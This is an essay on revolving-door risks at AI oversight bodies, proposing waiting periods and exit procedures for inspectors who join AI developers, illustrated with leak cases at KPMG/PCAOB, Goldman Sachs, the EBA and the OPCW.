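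The inspectorate of 100 people loses about 14 a year. If everyone earns $200,000 a year and each leaver waits six months on full pay, the annual cost is 14 × $100,000, or $1.4 million, which is 7% of the $20 million payroll. A 12-month wait would cost $2.8 million. The cost would be lower in practice, because people who retire or become schoolteachers don't need to wait. If only half the leavers went to developers or other restricted employers, six months' pay would cost $700,000.

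The cost to the leaver can be much higher. Suppose B offers the inspector $1 million a year. During a six-month wait she would lose $500,000 and receive $100,000 from the inspectorate, so the wait would cost her $400,000. Matching that salary during the wait for all 14 leavers would cost the inspectorate $7 million a year. A public body is unlikely to pay that, so it would have to accept that some candidates will turn down its jobs.

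Governments could recover the $1.4 million through a levy on developers. Split equally among five companies, it would come to $280,000 each, a small sum for a business training frontier models. The inspectorate should collect the levy and pay the leavers itself, because inspectors who expected a developer to pay them after they left would have a reason to please it.

### How restrictions affect recruitment and behaviour

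Economists have studied job restrictions mostly for their effects on recruitment and on how strictly officials regulate. They have little direct evidence on whether a waiting period keeps former inspectors from revealing secrets.

Senior US federal officials may not contact their former agency on behalf of others for a year after leaving. For many of them, the restriction applies only if their basic pay exceeds a threshold, which was about $195,000 in 2025. Using federal payroll records, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found an unusual cluster of salaries just below the threshold, which suggests that some officials wanted to avoid the restriction. The cluster was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent dealings with well-paying industries. In those agencies, about a third of the regulators gave up roughly 5% of their potential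 pay to stay below the threshold. They also issued fewer rules, and the rules they did issue cost companies less to follow.

These officials accepted lower pay to avoid a mild restriction that still let them take any job. A ban on joining a developer would probably matter more to AI inspectors. The study also suggests that a salary threshold is a poor trigger for a waiting period, because staff can keep their pay below it. An inspector can avoid a rule based on access to secrets only by giving up that access, which leaves her with fewer secrets to protect.

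Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*, compared the commissioners who regulate electricity and other utilities in US states with and without laws restricting their later employment. Commissioners in states with these laws were less likely to move to the private sector afterwards. They also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The states may have differed in other ways, so the laws weren't necessarily the cause, but an inspectorate that needs scarce experts should take seriously the possibility that such restrictions would leave it with less expertise.

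The prospect of a job in industry may make some regulators stricter. deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator in 284 civil cases. Lawyers who later joined private firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill, though some evidence suggested the opposite for those based in Washington. If AI inspectors behave similarly, a ban on industry jobs could remove one of their reasons to do thorough work.

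A restriction can also help an employer keep its staff. Michigan began to enforce non-compete agreements in 1985, apparently because legislators repealed an old ban on them by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8% less than inventors in comparable states. The effect was stronger for people with narrow technical specialities, which many AI inspectors have. An oversight body might therefore lose fewer people each year after introducing a waiting period, but find it harder to recruit new ones.

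Together, these studies support a short paid wait that applies only to people with recent access to secrets, but they don't show how long it should be. Six months seems a reasonable starting point for inspectors who know unpublished training methods, and three months for those who know only test results.

### California's rule against non-competes

Many of the developers that former inspectors might join are in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court invalidated a contract restriction that barred an accountant for 18 months from working for clients he had recently served at his old firm. A clause that kept an embedded assessor from joining a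 developer she had assessed would look very similar.

California laws in force since 2024 also make it unlawful for an employer to include a void non-compete in an employment contract or to try to enforce one, wherever the employee signed it. If a London evaluator's former employee moves to San Francisco, a Californian court may therefore refuse to enforce her non-compete, and she may be able to sue the evaluator for trying to enforce it.

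The courts are more lenient towards agreements between two businesses. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court decided that judges should consider whether such a restraint is reasonable instead of striking it down automatically. OpenAI's cool-off clause may therefore be easier to enforce if it binds the evaluator as an organisation, for instance by barring it from sending the same person to a rival for six months. It would still be hard to stop that person from resigning and joining the rival.

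Paid notice has a similar problem. In Britain, an employer can put a departing employee on paid leave for several months, during which she is still employed and can't work for a competitor. But most employees in California can quit at any time, which ends the leave.

Even unenforceable non-competes affect what workers do. Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers for *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020). People who had signed non-competes were less likely to move to competitors, even in states that wouldn't enforce them, and many gave the agreement as a reason for turning down an offer. An oversight body shouldn't exploit this by asking staff to sign a clause it knows to be void. Doing so would create legal risk in California and mislead the people it relies on to be honest.

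Section 16600 voids contracts but doesn't restrict what legislatures may enact. California itself bars some former state officials from lobbying their old agencies for a year after they leave. Federal law also overrides conflicting state law, so the ban on senior bank examiners applies in both San Francisco and New York. Congress could impose a similar ban on people who leave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and extend it to jobs at competitors of the developers they tested.

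A British statute would have less effect on a former inspector who had moved to California. A British court could fine her, but American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments. Parliament could instead bar any company that sells AI models in Britain from employing a former inspector before her waiting period ends. A large developer with British customers could not easily ignore that. An international inspectorate would need the same rule in every country where its inspectors might find work, so its treaty should require each member state to enact the ban in its own law.

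## Handling a resignation, from notice to the new employer

A waiting period can keep the inspector out of B for six months, but it doesn't stop her from copying A's files in her last week at the oversight body, or from answering questions about A once she gets to B. The body also needs a procedure for departures. It should begin when she first discusses a job with B and finish only when B has accepted some duties of its own:

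1. The inspector declares the job talks. If she keeps quiet, she may go on examining A.
2. Her manager takes her off every case that involves the prospective employer or its competitors, so that she doesn't learn new secrets or judge a company she hopes to join.
3. The IT staff close her access to those cases the same day. Otherwise she can still read the files of a case she has left.
4. Security staff review what she has opened, copied and printed, including in the weeks before she declared the talks. Someone who means to take files may well do it before giving notice.
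5. She hands back devices and papers, including anything at home, so that no forgotten or hidden copy goes with her.
6. In a debrief, she gets a list of what she must keep secret. Without one, she could break her duty by honest mistake.
7. The body writes to the new employer about the work she may not do. Her new manager might otherwise give her that work without knowing of any restriction.
8. The new employer signs an undertaking to respect those limits. If it only receives a letter, it can decide for itself what the letter means.
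9. The body tells its remaining staff not to discuss cases with her, because friends could supply new secrets long after her own access has ended.

### Audit inspectors who moved to KPMG

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of American audit firms. It picks a sample of each firm's audits and keeps its choice secret until shortly before the inspection, so the firm can't tidy up the files. In 2013 it inspected 50 KPMG audits and found deficiencies in 23 of them (46%, up from 34% a year earlier). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) criticized this rate, and KPMG began recruiting from the PCAOB. What followed is unusually well documented because KPMG admitted the facts set out in the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

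Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team inspecting KPMG, left to join the firm in spring 2015. Shortly before he went, he copied inspection files from an internal database to his office computer, and on his last day he moved them to a personal hard drive. He also took paper documents and kept others he had already brought home. He now had the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing the audits.

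On his first day at KPMG, 4 May, Sweet had lunch with several partners. He later testified that David Middendorf, who ran the firm's audit-quality group, asked whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank's audit, and told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within days Sweet had handed over the whole list of planned inspections. By then the PCAOB had told KPMG about fewer than half of them. KPMG had already locked nearly all the audit files, so it apparently changed none of them, but it had Sweet explain to some audit partners why the PCAOB had picked their work.

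Cynthia Holder was still a PCAOB inspector when her friend Sweet started pressing KPMG to hire her. On 12 May she sent him a confidential document he had asked for, and in June she told him that the PCAOB had cancelled an inspection. She joined KPMG in August. According to *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Pleads Guilty To Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, she broke PCAOB rules by continuing to work on KPMG inspections while she sought the job, and she took more confidential information when she left the PCAOB.

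Jeffrey Wada stayed at the PCAOB, where he was by then inspecting a different firm. In March 2016, angry at missing a promotion, he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG allowed its staff 45 days after each audit report to assemble the final file. That period had not ended, so they were able to review and revise the papers for seven banks. In January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list for that year, along with his résumé. In February he texted her that he had "the grocery list" and passed on what she took to be the final selection of 47 audits.

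The leaks seem to have helped KPMG a great deal. In the 2016 inspections, the PCAOB did not criticize how KPMG had checked banks' general reserves for bad loans, although it had often found fault with this work before. After learning of the scheme, the PCAOB inspected ten more bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in that area in six. These were different audits, so the comparison is rough.

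In April 2016 Sweet also sent a KPMG partner the PCAOB's confidential comments on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win business from a different Spanish bank. This is the closest parallel to an AI inspector who takes one company's test results to another.

The scheme ended in February 2017, when Sweet warned a KPMG partner that the PCAOB would inspect her audit. The partner suspected that the information was confidential, her concerns reached the firm's management, and KPMG reported the matter to the PCAOB. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) shows that the penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams, in which staff shared answers and some lowered the pass mark, so the amount doesn't measure how seriously the SEC took the leaks alone. Some of the criminal convictions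 in the case were later overturned, but KPMG's admissions don't depend on them.

A review of Sweet's downloads before his last day might have caught the copying, and a computer that blocked private drives would have prevented the final transfer. Holder had not declared her job talks, so her managers could not enforce the PCAOB's rule against inspecting a prospective employer. Wada had already left the KPMG cases but still had access to their inspection lists. He read the 2016 names aloud, so a search of his email would not have found them, but a log showing that he had opened another team's list might have prompted questions.

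KPMG now locks its files within two business days, so advance notice of an inspection stays useful for much less time. An AI inspectorate could get similar protection by making each developer hand over a fixed checkpoint before its staff could learn what the next test covers.

### A bank examiner who moved to Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal examined banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York until March 2014 and joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs that July. He had led the supervision of a Goldman client, which the court papers call Bank A. When he left the New York Fed, he signed a form that barred him for a year from accepting pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant of Bank A. According to an administrative law judge's account in the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), Goldman's outside lawyers thought the form ruled out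 only direct dealings with Bank A, so he could still work on its business within Goldman. On Bansal's first day, his managing director, Joseph Jiampietro, asked him to join an internal call about Bank A.

In August Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of an unpublished Federal Reserve framework for examining how banks manage risk, and asked him not to distribute them. Jiampietro replied that he wouldn't. Three days later Goldman gave another bank a presentation that included passages copied or paraphrased from the framework.

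On 23 September Bansal had dinner with former colleagues from the New York Fed. Afterwards he emailed Jiampietro that Bank A's regulators would not raise its confidential management rating at a meeting the next day. The two spoke by phone until 10:50 pm. Within a minute Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer, and they talked for about an hour. He denied passing on the rating in that call, but he shared it with Goldman colleagues the next morning.

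Bansal also had a regular source, Jason Gross, a junior employee of the New York Fed. Gross sent confidential documents to Bansal's personal email address, and Bansal forwarded them to colleagues, according to the Inquirer's *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in 'revolving-door' case*. Courthouse News reported that Bansal obtained about 35 documents from a former co-worker.

Goldman fired Bansal and his direct supervisor and reported the matter to the authorities, but it still had to pay two penalties. American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case* reported that the bank paid New York State's financial regulator $50 million in 2015 and accepted a three-year ban on some advisory work in the state. The Federal Reserve Board imposed a further $36.3 million penalty in 2016.

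The New York Fed's written restriction was poor because it specified who could pay Bansal rather than what he could work on. A better notice would have barred him from any work concerning Bank A, whether or not he met its staff, and named someone at the Fed to ask if in doubt. The Fed also needed Goldman to agree to its reading of the restriction. According to a law firm's summary (Orrick, 2015), the state regulator's complaint was that Goldman had failed to keep Bansal off Bank A's business.

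A clearer notice would not have stopped Gross or the colleagues at dinner. Bansal's access had ended months earlier, and what he learned that evening was new. A ban on discussing cases therefore has to cover remaining staff as well as the person leaving, and remaining staff should have to report any former colleague who asks about a case.

The parties disagreed about whether Bansal resigned or the Fed dismissed him for poor performance. An oversight body should follow the same steps in either case, though when it dismisses someone, it can end their access before telling them.

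### The European Banking Authority's director

Adam Farkas, executive director of the European Banking Authority (EBA), left to run the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for large banks. Nobody showed that he leaked anything. The case is useful because the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, published a record, with dates, of how the EBA handled his departure.

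A recruitment firm contacted Farkas on AFME's behalf on 18 April 2019, and interviews followed from May to July. AFME offered him the job on 29 July, and he told the EBA's chairperson on 1 August. During those 105 days he did not recuse himself from any work, and he worked on the EU's version of new international bank rules, which mattered to AFME's members. If a rule had required him to declare only a firm offer, the EBA would have learned of the move only three days earlier.

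He then took three weeks' leave. When he came back on 26 August, he withdrew from all regulatory and supervisory work, but the EBA did not cut his access to confidential information until 23 September, 53 days after he told the chairperson. For the last four weeks of that time, he was at work and could still read files on subjects he was no longer allowed to handle. The EBA wrote to AFME about its safeguards on 11 February 2020, ten days after he started there, and AFME replied six days later that it had set up an internal protocol.

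In May 2020 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found two instances of maladministration. The EBA had failed to forbid the move, and it had failed to withdraw his access as soon as it knew of his plans. It had imposed fairly strict conditions, including a two-year ban on lobbying it and 18 months in which he could not help AFME on topics close to his recent work, but O'Reilly thought that it had no effective way to monitor them. She wrote that even with the best intentions he "cannot be made to forget" what he knew. No step of an exit procedure can remove what a person remembers, which is the reason to combine the procedure with a waiting period.

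The EBA accepted the European Ombudsman's recommendations. Its new policy, described in her *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR*, requires staff to tell their manager when they take part in job negotiations that could seem to affect their independence. Once the EBA learns that someone intends to leave, it normally suspends their access to confidential information. It then considers whether the new job creates a conflict of interest while the person is still on staff or would create one after they leave.

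An AI inspectorate could copy most of the EBA's procedure, but not the exceptions. The EBA doesn't normally suspend access for staff moving to EU institutions, international organisations or the public sector in the European Economic Area. That makes sense for a bank regulator, because banks are the most interested in its secrets, but governments may want AI developers' secrets as much as companies do.

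### An AI inspector with an offer from B

Suppose the inspector finished a two-week examination of A last month and knows which tests the oversight body has planned for B's next model. A recruiter for B phones, and the inspector says she is interested.

She tells her manager that day, on a form that records who called and what they asked. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, doesn't specifically cover job talks, so the body needs its own form. Her manager takes her off all work on A, B and C, and by evening the IT staff have closed her access to those case files and related chat channels. A may also have given her an account on its own systems during the examination, and only A can close it. The body can ask A to close it without saying why, since she hasn't decided to leave.

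Inspectors will only declare talks this early if it doesn't hurt them. The body should promise not to hold a declaration against anyone and to restore access if the talks fail. It can also let the waiting period run from the day an inspector's access ends, as the EU banking directive does, so that declaring at once lets the inspector start the new job sooner. If such a rule had applied to Farkas, he could have started his new job 105 days sooner by declaring the talks on 18 April instead of 1 August.

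The amount of work lost is modest. If 20 of 100 inspectors entered job talks each year and each spent three weeks away from sensitive cases, the body would lose 60 weeks of inspection work, a little more than one person's work for a year.

Security staff go through the logs on Friday. They should look back to well before the recruiter's call, perhaps 90 days, because she may have been thinking of leaving for some time. An analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago stole confidential files shortly before he resigned for a new job, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois' *Former Senior Analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago Pleads Guilty*. American Banker's *Ex-Fed employee admits to stealing bank stress-test data* reported that a Federal Reserve employee in Washington, who was leaving after a poor evaluation, came in over several weekends and printed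 more than 50 restricted documents. The review therefore has to cover printers and out-of-hours visits as well as downloads. She was examining A for part of those 90 days and may have opened hundreds of files for legitimate reasons, so the staff should compare the files with the tasks she had at the time.

B makes its offer on Monday, and she asks the body for permission to accept. On Wednesday the body gives her written permission to join B six months after the Thursday on which it closed her access, subject to limits on her work. She resigns the same day and hands in her laptop, phone, pass and notebooks. She also searches her home and private accounts, and signs a statement that she has kept nothing. The statement won't stop someone willing to lie, but it makes an honest person search more carefully. Before reissuing the laptop, the body should make an exact copy of its contents and keep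 it in case a leak comes to light later.

The debrief is on Thursday, a week after the recruiter's call. Someone who knows the examination of A goes through what she learned with her and gives her a written list of the restrictions. B needs to know about them too, but the letter to B has to be vaguer. If it told B not to ask her about the method A abandoned, it would reveal that A had abandoned it.

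| What she knows | Her own list | The letter to B |
|---|---|---|
| The training method A abandoned | "A's training experiments, as its staff described them to you" | "No part in choosing training methods until 12 months after her access ended" |
| A way past A's biological-weapons filter | "Weaknesses in A's safeguards, until we tell you that A has repaired them" | "No questions about other developers' safeguards" |
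| Tests planned for B's next model | "All test plans and questions, until we tell you that we no longer use them" | "No part in preparing models for our inspections until we agree in writing" |

The letter goes to B's general counsel on Friday, with an undertaking for B to sign within ten days. It should not go only to the manager who wants to hire her. At KPMG, Middendorf and Thomas Whittle, the partner Sweet reported to, were themselves asking for the secrets and might have signed any undertaking. The undertaking should commit B to respect the limits, name a lawyer she can consult, report any leak and let the oversight body check which projects she has worked on. Because B makes this promise about its own staffing, California's rule against non-competes should be less of an obstacle than it would be to a clause in her contract.

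If B refuses to sign, a body with the power to forbid the job can withhold its permission until B agrees. A voluntary body like the UK's AI Security Institute is in a weaker position, so it would do better to put the undertaking into its testing agreement with every developer before anyone resigns. Developers have a reason to accept such a term, since each could be in A's position next time.

On the same Friday, the body tells A that one of its former examiners is joining a competitor, and asks whether A has repaired the weakness she found. A will be less angry to hear of the move from the body than from the press. The body also sends her colleagues a short notice saying that they may stay friends with her but may not discuss cases. Other staff begin replacing the tests for B's next model that she knew about. Just before she starts at B, the body reminds her and B's general counsel of the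 limits and asks which team she will join.

### What B should do

B's duties start before it makes an offer. Its interviewers can ask how she would design a test for cyberattack skills, but not what she found when she tested A or what the oversight body plans to test next. The Federal Reserve Board's *In the Matter of The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc*, the published file on its penalty, alleges that Jiampietro used his contacts with Bansal during the hiring process to ask about regulatory and supervisory matters. If B keeps a written list of its questions, it can defend itself against a similar charge.

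B should also be clear about why it wants her. KPMG hired Sweet to improve its inspection results, and he testified that when he hesitated over confidential information, Middendorf told him to "add value". A manager with that goal will be tempted to ask for the test plans, so B should put her under someone who isn't responsible for passing inspections, and it shouldn't tie her bonus to the results.

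On her first day, B should have her confirm in writing that she has brought no documents, and should block transfers from private drives and email accounts. Sweet loaded his stolen files onto a KPMG computer soon after he arrived. B can also set its email system to flag files that carry the oversight body's confidentiality markings. The Federal Reserve framework that Bansal sent had such markings, and the Board criticised Goldman for failing to monitor email for such material. It ordered Goldman to train the relevant staff at least once a year, and to teach them whom to tell if they came across confidential material.

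That training matters because people who receive secrets tend to assume that somebody else has checked whether they can be shared. Jiampietro testified that if Bansal told him something, he assumed Bansal was allowed to, and that Goldman had never trained him to recognise confidential supervisory information. The judge left Jiampietro's culpability for a hearing, and in 2022 Jiampietro agreed to a permanent ban from banking (Federal Reserve Board, 2022). B's staff should assume that anything a former inspector knows about another developer is off limits until a lawyer says otherwise.

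If a secret does reach B, the person who notices has to be able to report it above her manager. A subordinate told KPMG's vice chair of audit, Scott Marcello, in early 2016 that staff had obtained confidential PCAOB information, and the scheme ran for another year. The PCAOB (2022) found that he had failed to take appropriate action and fined him $100,000, which he accepted without admitting or denying the findings. B's lawyers should also secure the evidence before they question anyone. Prosecutors said that after KPMG's investigation began, Holder deleted messages, and Sweet burned evidence of the 2017 list and gave the firm's lawyers a false account.

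B can't make its researchers forget a remark the way it can delete a file. Suppose a colleague asks the inspector whether a certain training method is worth trying, and she blurts out "A gave up on that." The colleague should report the conversation to B's lawyers and repeat it to nobody else, and the lawyers should tell the oversight body. If B had already planned to test the method, it should still run the experiment and keep dated records of the results. This may use computing time on a method that doesn't work, but if B then drops the method, it can show that it did so because of its own results.

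## Investigating and punishing a breach

If B's lawyers report that the inspector blurted out A's secret, the oversight body has a witness and knows the date of the leak. If the colleague who heard her keeps quiet, the body lacks both a witness and a date, and A would have to prove the leak in some other way.

### Proving a leak that left no file

A copied file usually leaves evidence at both the oversight body and the former employee's new employer. Investigators can compare the oversight body's logs and its image of her old work laptop with what a court-ordered search finds on the new employer's computers. If she passed on something she remembered, they have to rely on witnesses, and the people who know most about the disclosure have little reason to talk.

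To win under US federal trade-secret law, A must show that the information was a trade secret and that someone disclosed or used it without consent, knowing or having reason to know that it came with a duty of secrecy. A can prove most of this from its own records and the inspection agreement, but the disclosure or use is harder to prove.

The inspector can't defend herself by pointing out that she took no documents. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), a pension analyst left his firm and won 15 of its clients, whose details he had memorised. The Ohio Supreme Court held that a memorised client list can be a trade secret just as a written one can. But a breach would be harder for A to detect than it was for the analyst's old firm, which could see which clients had left, because A can't see which experiments B decided not to run.

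Courts accept indirect evidence, typically that the defendant had access to a secret and then produced something very similar. This doesn't work well when the secret is that a method failed, because the new employer's model contains no trace of the method. Suppose 1,000 former inspectors join rivals knowing about such a failure, and 100 of them reveal it. The new employer drops the method in 90 of those 100 cases, but also in 360 of the other 900, because the method works badly. Of the 450 employers that drop it, only 90 (20%) do so because of a leak, while a civil court normally requires a probability above 50%.

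B's internal records could change the odds. If B had already scheduled the experiment and cancelled it in her first month, that would look much more suspicious. If such a cancellation followed 50 of the 100 leaks but occurred in only 45 of the 900 innocent cases, the probability of a leak would be about 53%. These figures are invented, but they show why A needs to see B's schedule. A can usually demand such records only after a judge lets the case proceed, and xAI's suit against OpenAI didn't get that far.

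The oversight body can detect a leak of its test questions more easily. Suppose B's model correctly answers 90% of 200 old questions and 70% of 200 new ones of the same difficulty. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. But B may have recorded the old questions during an earlier inspection, so the gap doesn't prove that a person leaked them. If each inspector knows a different set of questions, and B's model does unusually well on only one set, there are far fewer people to suspect.

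### Acting before there is proof

Some American courts will intervene before a former employee has disclosed anything. They rely on the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which holds that a new job can be so similar to the old one that the person couldn't do it without using the old employer's secrets.

The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond managed PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. He accepted a job at Quaker, which sold the competing drinks Gatorade and Snapple. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months and permanently barred him from disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The judges doubted that he could make decisions about Gatorade without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. They also held it against him that he hadn't been candid with PepsiCo about leaving.

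The reasoning fits an inspector whose job at B is to choose training methods. But A never employed her, so A would be asking a court to extend a doctrine that developed in disputes between employers and their own staff.

California rejects the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court objected that it creates a non-compete after the fact, which the employee never agreed to and had no chance to bargain over. Maryland's highest court also rejected it in 2004. The federal trade-secrets law of 2016 takes a middle position. A judge may not stop someone from taking a job, and may attach conditions to it only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.

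These objections seem right to me for ordinary employees, and they apply to inspectors too.

A paid waiting period protects A in much the same way, and she accepts it before she sees any secrets.

### The OPCW's procedure

Suppose the chemist who left the OPCW tells her new employer which reactor design a competitor abandoned. Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, the director-general must investigate if a member state alleges a breach or if there is "sufficient indication" of one. To force an investigation, the competitor has to persuade its government to allege a breach.

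The director-general begins with a preliminary review. If the evidence would support a finding of breach, he can collect documents, interview staff and consult the company, but he may not use coercion. Serving staff must provide facts relevant to the investigation. Meanwhile, he can suspend a suspect or cut off her access. If the work takes longer than three months, he should report on progress to those entitled to the full findings, other than the suspects.

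He then writes a full confidential report and a version without the secrets, which any member state can request. In the report, he has to assess whether the breach was deliberate, how much damage it did and whether anybody gained from it. If there was no breach, the report should clear the accused.

The policy's penalties for a former employee are a written censure, a ban on future employment at the OPCW, and the loss of financial or other entitlements, such as those in its provident fund. The director-general can impose them without first asking the Joint Disciplinary Committee for a recommendation.

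Criminal punishment depends on governments. International officials have functional immunity, which protects them from national courts for their official acts, even after they leave. The director-general may consider waiving it only for a serious breach that caused damage, and only if he has established individual responsibility. Immunity probably wouldn't protect the chemist, because she spoke to her new employer after her service ended. Even without immunity, a prosecutor needs a national law that she broke, and the policy leaves those laws to each state.

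Disputes between a member state and the OPCW over a breach go to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five regions. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations, although two states in dispute can agree to binding arbitration. Companies have no right to bring a case. Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff.

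### Sanctions that still work after someone leaves

| Sanction | Effect on someone who has left |
|---|---|
| Dismissal, demotion or loss of access | None |
| Written censure | Harms her reputation, if future employers hear of it |
| Ban on rehiring | Matters only if she wants to return |
| Loss of entitlements | Works while the organisation still owes or holds money for her |
| Deduction from an EU official's pension | Works once she draws the pension |
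| Court order to hand over profits | Works if a court has jurisdiction and can identify the profits |
| Prosecution | Needs a criminal law that covers her, and a waiver if immunity applies |

An AI inspectorate could stop paying a former employee who breached her duties during a paid waiting period. At the salaries assumed earlier, she would lose at most $100,000, which is not much to someone about to earn $1 million a year at B.

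It could also punish conduct that is easier to prove than a disclosure. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 without submitting it for the review his contract required. The government didn't claim the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him give up his earnings from it because he had skipped the review. An inspector's agreement could similarly require her to get permission before working on a restricted topic. B's staff records would show whether she had done so, so nobody would need to prove what she told her colleagues. In California, the requirement would be safer in B's own undertaking.

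### The Douma leaks

The OPCW used its procedure against two former inspectors after documents leaked about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, a Syrian town, in April 2018. Its final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In May a website published an inspector's engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma. The inspector argued that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). Supporters of the Syrian government took this as proof that rebels had staged the attack. A separate OPCW team concluded in 2023 that the attack came from a Syrian air force helicopter.

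The director-general, Fernando Arias, ordered an investigation in July 2019. Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, said he had put her in charge, with two outside investigators to help her. They interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) called the two men Inspectors A and B, but both have since written about the case under their own names, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan.

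Henderson had asked university professors to help with his study, against his team leader's instructions. He had given them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but forensic examiners found documents and images on it that the OPCW had classified as "highly protected". Investigators also found that he had shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

Whelan left in August 2018 and was still bound by his five-year secrecy agreement, which the OPCW says covers use as well as disclosure. The investigators found that he had continued to contact staff about the Douma case and had disclosed "highly protected" information to some who weren't entitled to it. Unlike an inspector who joins a rival, he was talking to people inside the organisation.

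Professional investigators spent seven months on the inquiry and found that the assessment had been handled improperly, but they couldn't establish whether either man or someone else had sent it to the website. Henderson refused to name the people he had shared it with. According to the report, both men refused to cooperate, although Whelan had offered to review the draft on conditions that the OPCW rejected.

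The OPCW censured both men, and Whelan says it barred him for life from working there. The ban carried some weight because the OPCW had rehired each of them once before. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reported in 2020 that they might face legal action, but the later accounts of Whelan's case describe no prosecution.

Both men say they were exposing the suppression of findings that didn't fit the official conclusion. Henderson, in *OPCW whistleblower calls out next phase of Syria's chemical weapons deception*, writes that management ignored their attempts to raise the alarm. Whelan (2026) says he wrote to Arias in March 2019 to complain that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. Arias replied in June and reminded Whelan of his secrecy agreement. Whelan then asked two former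 colleagues to help him reach Arias, and a senior official told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person".

Arias answered the criticism in a briefing to member states. Al-Bab quotes him as saying that the two "are not whistleblowers" but people who couldn't accept that the evidence didn't support their views. The OPCW pointed out that Henderson had never belonged to the fact-finding team and that most of the analysis took place after Whelan had left. It also said that Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report. A summary in United Nations (2020) records one inspector saying that he wasn't a whistleblower either, and that science and engineering should settle the matter.

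Whelan challenged his punishment at the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The tribunal ruled for him in late 2025. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, which is sympathetic to Whelan, it set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 because the organisation had not properly informed him of the charges. It awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. He had originally asked for €350,000.

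The ruling concerned procedure and did not decide what happened in Douma. Whelan's supporters find some backing for his complaint in an OPCW filing, quoted in Maté (2026), *'Highly Protected'*, which said that the toxicologists' information "was not included in the Final Report". Maté, who has long disputed that there was a chemical attack, calls this an admission of censorship, but the statement confirms only the omission, not the motive. He acknowledges that another toxicologist, consulted for the 2023 report, found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine, but criticises how the OPCW framed that expert's task.

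The OPCW would have had a stronger case if it had given Whelan precise written charges and time to answer them. The tribunal expects organisations to prove misconduct beyond reasonable doubt before they punish it, as Kluwer Patent Blog's *Tribunal ILO reverses dismissals, downgrading SUEPO leaders* (2018) explains in reporting another case. That standard is hard to meet when the leak was by word of mouth. An AI inspectorate should also have someone other than its head decide such cases. Arias ordered the investigation, received Whelan's complaints and imposed the sanction, so even a fair decision would have looked biased.

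### When a regulator's secret isn't property

American prosecutors have often charged people who leak official secrets with fraud, which carries heavier penalties than the secrecy laws do. Fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and David Blaszczak's case raised the question of whether a regulator's plans count as property.

Blaszczak worked at the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, before he became a consultant to hedge funds. Prosecutors said that a friend still at the agency told him about planned cuts in payments for certain treatments, and that fund managers used the tips to bet against the affected companies. A jury convicted him and three others of fraud and related offences in 2018, and an appeals court upheld the convictions the next year.

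In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), a case about officials who closed traffic lanes for political revenge, the Supreme Court decided that interfering with a regulatory choice isn't taking property. It told the appeals court to reconsider Blaszczak's case. In December 2022 that court ruled two to one that the agency's confidential plans were not its property, because they concerned how it would regulate and had no direct commercial value to it. The dissenting judge thought that an agency's right to keep information to itself was enough to make the information property.

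In 2019, a jury convicted KPMG's David Middendorf and the PCAOB's Jeffrey Wada of wire fraud over the PCAOB's stolen inspection lists. Prosecutors conceded that the convictions couldn't stand after *Blaszczak*, and the courts threw them out.

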